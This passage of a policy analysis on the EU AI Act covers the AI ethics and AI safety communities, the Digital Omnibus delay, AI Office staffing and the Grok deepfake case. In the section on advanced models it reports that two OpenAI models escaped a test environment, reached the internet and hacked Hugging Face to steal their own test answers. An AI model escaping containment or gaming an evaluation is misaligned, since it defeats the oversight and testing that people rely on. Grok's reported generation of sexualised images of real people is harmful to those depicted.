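The Transformer article also contains the clearest reply to critics such as CEPS. Its writer acknowledges that the two camps quarrel, but argues that both supported the AI Act and that technology companies are the real opponent, citing Corporate Europe Observatory's findings on how companies lobbied over the Act. The claim of shared support is broadly true of the 2023 campaign over general-purpose AI. It does not answer AlgorithmWatch's worry about priorities, because people who support a law can still disagree about which part of it deserves the most money and staff.

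Safety organisations in Brussels have made their clearest commitments to fundamental rights in texts about specific rules, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 position paper and the 2025 letter about the Code. Rights are less prominent in how the institute describes itself. Uuk writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that it works to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks" and that its two priorities in Europe are the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. An organisation that leaves rights off its list of priorities does not necessarily oppose them, but it is likely to put its effort elsewhere when time is short.

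### Effective altruism in the AI Office

In a March 2026 comment article for the regulatory news service MLex, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism. Bertuzzi described effective altruism as competing with a human rights tradition of AI ethics to decide which risks the EU should put first, and wrote that a focus on catastrophe "holds increasing sway" and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies.

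The part of the MLex article that can be read without a subscription contains no names, no figures and no definition of a "link". The word could cover a former job at a safety organisation funded by effective altruists, a research grant, or attendance at a few meetings, and these would be very different grounds for concern.

Some effective altruists tried to get jobs at the European Commission. In February 2024, *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024), a post on the movement's online forum, advised readers on how to join. Candidates needed EU citizenship, a second EU language and a master's degree, and could already take a recruitment test. The post mentions that interested people were writing to heads of unit. It also gives an ordinary reason why the Commission might hire from this group. The Commission had to recruit quickly at salaries far below those of technology companies,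 and people who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous have a strong motive to accept less money. The post does not report who got the jobs.

Commission Vice-President Virkkunen later said that most of the unit's more than 40 staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Her reply neither confirms nor contradicts Bertuzzi, since a cybersecurity specialist can also be an effective altruist.

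Even if Bertuzzi is right about the links, they do not show how officials decide. A safety unit that concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control may be following its members' beliefs, or it may be following the Code, which attaches the strictest duties to these risks. To tell which, an outsider would need cases in which the law left officials a real choice. For example, a company might decide not to assess discrimination as a systemic risk, and officials could accept or challenge that decision. If they routinely accepted such decisions while questioning every gap in a cyber assessment, the concern would have much better support.

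The article is still evidence that the Brussels press was presenting the dispute as a contest between two schools of thought. Three years earlier, journalists had described it mainly as a quarrel among researchers over an open letter.

### Who signed the letters on the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave the two communities an occasion to cooperate because it reopened a law that both had supported. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), but campaigners had begun to organise months earlier.

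The first major letter was EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). ECNL, CDT Europe, EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC drafted it, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). The signatories opposed any plan to "stop the clock" on the Act. They rejected the argument that companies needed more time because technical standards were late, saying industry was mainly responsible for the delay.

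In November 2025, shortly before the proposal came out, a much larger group signed EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025). The signatories, who included trade unions and environmental groups, defended data protection and privacy laws as well as the AI Act.

In February 2026, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* addressed a single provision, which requires providers that decide their own system is not high-risk to register that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement and estimated that doing so would save a company €100. The signatories replied that without registration neither the public nor the authorities would know how many companies had exempted themselves. Parliament and the Council both put the requirement back, but with less information in the database.

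Two letters in April 2026 made different demands. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the European hospital federation HOPE, asked legislators to keep AI in products such as medical devices and toys directly under the AI Act. A week later, a letter from EDRi (2026) asked the three institutions to reject the whole Omnibus.

The table shows which groups signed among three organisations on or near the safety side: The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute.

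| Letter | Main demand | Organisations | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Do not delay or reopen the AI Act | 43 | The Future Society |
| November 2025 | Stop reopening digital rights laws | 133 | None of the three |
| February 2026 | Keep the duty to register exemptions | 52 | None of the three |
| 8 April 2026 | Keep AI in regulated products under the Act | 32 | Pour Demain |
| 15 April 2026 | Reject the Omnibus | 41 | None of the three |

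AlgorithmWatch also signed the July letter, two months before it declared genuine dialogue with longtermists impossible. It was then working for the same goal as The Future Society, an organisation close to AI safety. This is not a contradiction, since The Future Society need not hold longtermist views, but it suggests that AlgorithmWatch objects mainly to longtermism rather than to every group that worries about advanced AI.

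Pour Demain's signature is the more revealing of the two. The July letter opposed a delay that might also have affected the rules on general-purpose models, so an organisation worried mainly about those models had its own reasons to sign. The letter of 8 April was about toys and medical devices, so signing it gained Pour Demain nothing on the regulation of the most advanced models.

The missing signatures are harder to interpret, because groups miss letters when they are short of time, dislike a sentence, or want changes to a proposal that the others want to reject. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not sign three of the five letters, although it opposed the Omnibus publicly, and BEUC did not sign two. BEUC, CDT Europe and the Ada Lovelace Institute all signed the moderate letter on 8 April but not the call for outright rejection a week later, so the rights and consumer groups were divided among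 themselves on tactics.

The Future of Life Institute is more consistently absent, appearing on none of the five letters. The most likely reason is that the Omnibus did not change the duties for models with systemic risk, so the institute had little of its own to defend. If so, the two communities were dividing the work rather than disagreeing, and rights groups had to defend the postponed half of the Act largely without the institute.

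Rights groups do not seem to have counted on help from AI safety organisations. In March 2026, the European AI & Society Fund briefed donors on how campaigners were resisting the Omnibus. It named climate and labour groups as allies and mentioned a wider campaign of 470 organisations against deregulation, but did not mention AI safety organisations. Staff of EDRi and the Ada Lovelace Institute contributed to the briefing, so the list probably reflects how leading campaigners saw their situation.

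The rights groups did not treat safety organisations as opponents either. In the five letters, they blamed the Commission, industry and, in the November letter, powerful states. Nobody accused safety advocates of giving up the high-risk rules to save the rules on models. After the final deal, nine rights groups complained in a joint analysis from EDRi (2026) that the outcome "emboldens industry lobbying" and sets a dangerous precedent for other digital laws.

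The word "safety" also appears often in the letters, but it mostly means product safety. The signatories of the April letter about products were thinking of a toy that injures a child or a device that misleads a doctor. Some of them, including the German inspection association TÜV-Verband, certify products and so had a commercial interest in keeping the rules. The shared demand for "safety" therefore does not prove that anyone in the coalition was worried about losing control of AI.

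One proposal in the Omnibus created a conflict between two rights, protection from discrimination and privacy. The Commission wanted to let more companies use sensitive data, such as people's religion or sexual orientation, to check their systems for bias, and the European AI & Society Fund warned that they could misuse it. The AI safety community had no bearing on how difficult it was to choose between the two rights.

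### What the two research fields have in common

Letters and position papers come from people who want to persuade someone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure the distance between AI ethics and AI safety from research papers instead. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences, going back to 2018, and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The collection runs to July 2025. (The total of 3,550 is five lower than in another version of the study.)

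The two researchers first used software to group words that often occur together, and from these groups drew up 60 categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories. In a second round, papers could also receive categories from the other field's list. An ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or the reverse, counted as overlap.

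Ethics and safety papers shared concerns in seven areas of risk, including opaque systems, benchmarks, governance, deliberate misuse and a lack of openness about data. Their reasons for studying these areas often differed. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone to account after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering, a method with no counterpart in the ethics papers.

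The most hopeful result is that abstracts from the two fields became more similar over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculated how similar the lists from the two fields were in each year. The similarity grew mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. This may mean that safety researchers have taken up more of the concerns of AI ethics. As the two researchers point out, it may also mean that more people in both fields now write with AI tools, which make different texts sound alike.

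The study is only indirect evidence about the EU. It mainly compares fields, not European authors with others. The 35 sources of safety papers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but no Brussels campaign group. It omits legal research published outside the two ethics conferences, and lawyers write much of the European work on the AI Act. The researchers also left out "sociotechnical" safety, which brings social science into AI safety and so belongs partly to both fields. This omission probably makes the fields look further apart than they are.

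Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not study funding, lobbying or personal relations, which they think may be the main causes of open hostility. Two people can publish on the same risk and still compete for the same grant or official's attention. Finding out whether people in Brussels see one another as allies or rivals would require interviewing them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for sociological and anthropological research of this kind on both communities.

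## How the two sets of rules have been applied since 2025

Since 2025, European authorities have set start dates, hired staff, ordered technical standards and opened cases. The rules for general-purpose models are ahead of those for high-risk uses on both dates and standards. The most prominent case, however, concerns the rights of women and children whose photos a chatbot altered.

| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
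|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 for uses in Annex III, 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
| Start after the 2026 amendment | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement | From the new start dates | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Older products and models | Exempt until their design changes significantly, with a 2030 deadline for those meant for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
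| Technical standards | One published, others in preparation | None requested, Code of Practice instead |
| Main supervisor | National authorities | AI Office |

Some rules on rights started early. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. According to a timeline from Parliament's research service, the Act's penalties, including those for breaking the bans, followed in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine a model provider.

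### When legislators adopted the delay

The full Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the high-risk rules, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Official pages give different dates for the law. Parliament's research service puts its adoption on 29 May, which cannot be right because two parliamentary committees approved the negotiated text only on 2 June, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

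The Council of the EU completed the adoption on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026), so "May" is probably a slip for "June". The law was signed on 8 July, the date in its title. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

### The reasons for the delay

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards. Other reasons it gives are that governments were late in setting up national authorities and that keeping the original date could have made the rules much more expensive to carry out.

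A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into technical steps. Under Article 10, for example, the data used to develop a hiring program must be sufficiently representative, and a standard could specify how to measure that. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how AI providers should manage quality. If the high-risk rules had applied from their original start date, companies would have had no harmonised standard to follow on that date.

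The shortage of standards does not fully explain why only the high-risk rules were late. The rules for general-purpose models started on time, with the Code of Practice used in place of standards. Parliament's research service notes that the Commission had still not requested standards for these models by October 2026.

A similar code for high-risk AI would have been harder to write. The Code's safety chapter had to suit a few companies with broadly similar products, while the high-risk rules cover software for schools, courts, employers and border guards. But Parliament and the Council also list "common specifications" and "alternative guidance" among the missing documents. The Commission can write both itself, so it is partly to blame for the delay.

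Politicians gave competitiveness as a reason for the delay, as well as standards. In the Council's announcement, which appears in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, Marilena Raouna called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". Raouna was a minister from Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency. The announcement traces the law to two 2024 reports, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a call that November for a "simplification revolution". The delay was thus part of a much wider effort to reduce companies' costs, in which the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to chemicals.

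Rights groups blamed industry and its lobbying, while critics who consider the Act too demanding thought legislators had done too little. One of them, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Companies had similar complaints about the simplification drive as a whole. Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that they found the drive too slow, too costly and too complicated.

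None of these explanations involves AI safety. The delay also affects safety in the ordinary sense, because the postponed rules cover AI in medical devices, lifts and toys, and AI that helps run water and electricity supplies.

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so companies can now plan. The rules will start on those dates even if standards are still missing, but they cannot start earlier if standards are ready sooner.

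Some effects will outlast the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption was in the original Act, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off date. Parliament and the Council also clarified that one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software firm in the hospital example sells its first recruitment product in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk rules. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. Software firms often redesign their products, so many will lose the exemption sooner, but the exemption also gives them a reason to put off a redesign.

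### Staff

Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told Parliament, in the reply that Agence Europe reported, that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The two figures may come from different dates or cover different staff. By either count, the unit makes up a little over a quarter of the office. If 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected, the unit has between two and eight officials for each company.

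In 27 countries, national market surveillance authorities share the equivalent work on fundamental rights with equality bodies, data protection authorities and other rights bodies. Adding up the staff of all these bodies would be misleading, because most of their work has nothing to do with AI. Without a count of the people in each body who work on AI, nobody can say whether fundamental rights or systemic risk has more staff.

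The law treats the AI Office and the bodies that protect fundamental rights differently. In a new paragraph of Article 64, Parliament and the Council require "adequate resources" for the AI Office, though they give no figure. The amended Article 77, on the powers of rights bodies, has no such requirement. These bodies can ask for the documents that companies keep under the Act, but providers of high-risk systems don't have to write most of those documents until December 2027 at the earliest. An equality body that investigates a hiring program before then has to rely mainly on its powers under other laws.

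People on both sides of the debate think the AI Office is too small. On 18 May 2026, five members of Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that its plans for the office did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". They included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who had protested in 2025 when risks to rights became optional in the draft Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, from the safety side, has asked for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The whole office reported having fewer staff than that in June.

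The Omnibus also gave the office more AI systems to supervise. Unless its budget grows, this will leave less staff time for supervising models. So far, the demands have been for more staff overall, not for moving staff between the two tasks.

### Advanced models since August 2026

Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August. It can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with help from independent experts and access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

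Until then, the office had depended on companies' goodwill. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to access some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to their own test. Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

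In the article's paraphrase, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI called the incident a warning about two of "the four systemic risks" that the Commission had identified, evidently loss of control and cyber offence. Even in this discussion of enforcement, those four had come to stand for all systemic risks, although the Code's types of systemic risk also include risks to fundamental rights.

The office said in an FAQ, which the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor summarised in August, that its preferred first step is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. It will continue these talks and may intensify them, and it may use its formal powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns.

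This approach makes the office's work since August hard to judge from outside. A company can change its tests after talking to officials, without any public decision. If the office announces no investigation, it may have done nothing or got what it wanted. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials ask about discrimination as persistently as about cyberattacks, so the concern about effective altruism in the safety unit remains untested.

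The Commission also took much longer than four months to fine the platform X under the Digital Services Act. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about 28 months after the duties began. At the same pace, a comparable fine on a model provider would come around the end of 2028. The absence of a fine by now would therefore not be a sign of weakness, although the early proceedings against X did show other platforms that the Commission was willing to act.

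Another possible source of evidence is the safety frameworks in which companies describe how they assess and reduce dangers from their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta has not. It is still unclear whether any signatory fully assesses a risk to rights beyond the four specified risks. Published frameworks might not show this, because companies decide whether to assess such a risk fully for each model, in reports to the AI Office.

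The office could find out quickly. Christoph suggests that it begin by asking all signatories to show how they are keeping their commitments. The office could also ask which risks to rights each company considered and why it dropped any of them. If the office published a summary, rights advocates would learn whether the July 2025 compromise had changed what companies assess.

### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used short text instructions to get Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,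 2026) puts the number of images showing the sexual abuse of children at 23,000 or more.

The Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies the basis as Articles 34 and 35, which contain the Digital Services Act's own duties on systemic risk.

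The Commission had few alternatives. In January, the AI Act did not specifically ban such images, and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on models. Even if it could have enforced them, it might have had to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, a requirement that the Digital Services Act does not impose.

The Commission had also questioned X about Grok before the images spread. IT-Online reports that some of the questions it sent on 19 September 2025 were about antisemitic posts that Grok had written that summer. The €120 million fine that December was for deceptive design, unclear advertising and poor access to data for researchers, not for Grok.

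Vergnolle has studied the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the Digital Services Act. None of them mentions Grok. One calls material showing child sexual abuse a "highly adversarial area" but still classifies its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle also finds that the reports treat protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which does not help a child whose photo an adult uploads.

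Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X or closely related to it. X could argue that Grok is a separate service, and the Commission had not ruled on this by early December, more than ten months after it opened the investigation. Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot leave a service they have built in out of their assessments.

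When a company chooses which risks to assess, it can leave out the one that later matters most. The reports illustrate this danger, which also exists under the Code of Practice for harms to rights.

### The ban on "nudifier" apps

Legislators responded to Grok by adding two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act through the Omnibus, which also delayed the high-risk rules. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, made without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as police work and safety testing.

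Parliament and the Council set different conditions for those who sell AI systems and those who use them:

- **Providers** break the law if they sell a system that is meant to make such material. They also break it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering what it produces.
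- **Deployers** break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Accidental results do not count.

A private person who makes such images at home is not a deployer, so that case is left to criminal law and to the victim's rights under national law.

The popular name "nudifier ban" is too narrow, since the second condition for providers also covers general chatbots. Grok would probably have met the first half of that condition, because a short instruction was enough to produce last winter's images. The dispute would then be about whether its safeguards were adequate. But the Commission cannot apply the ban to those images.

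The ban also does not depend on the conditions that make it hard to treat a harm to rights as a systemic risk. Parliament and the Council justify it as protecting the dignity and privacy of victims, especially women, and the rights of children. As with the other bans, the maximum fine for violating it is more than twice the maximum for providers of models with systemic risk.

These provisions suggest that rights gained as well as lost ground after 2024. In March 2025, rights groups and two organisations close to the AI safety community asked the Commission to put images of sexual abuse back among the systemic risks. Legislators have now banned systems that make such images, without removing anything that safety advocates wanted. The ban took effect a year before the first high-risk rules are due to start.

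The ban is a narrow gain, however, and does nothing for a job applicant whom an AI system ranks unfairly. Hardly anyone defends these images in public, whereas many companies object to the cost of checking hiring software for bias. Members of Parliament also had to vote on the ban and the delay together, so it is unclear how many of the 423 members who voted in favour wanted both. Raouna presented the ban as proof that technological progress must go "hand in hand" with Europe's values, which may have made the rest of the law easier to defend.

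Enforcement will again involve several authorities. The AI Office is responsible for Grok on X, and national authorities are responsible for most small "nudifier" websites. Legislators want the Commission to start with the risk assessments that large platforms already make under the Digital Services Act. But officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. The Commission may therefore be unable to use what X has told it in the current investigation for a case under the new ban.

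On the day the EU's ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps took effect, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). It also opened a consultation, running until 8 January 2027, on draft guidelines for the ban, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A day later, which is too soon to judge the ban, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

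Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was the best response when the Commission had not finished enforcing the existing law. Vergnolle expects regulators to struggle with more disputed harms if they cannot get results in a case about child sexual abuse, where the illegality is least in doubt. The ban has one advantage over the existing law, because it also covers websites and apps too small for the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties.
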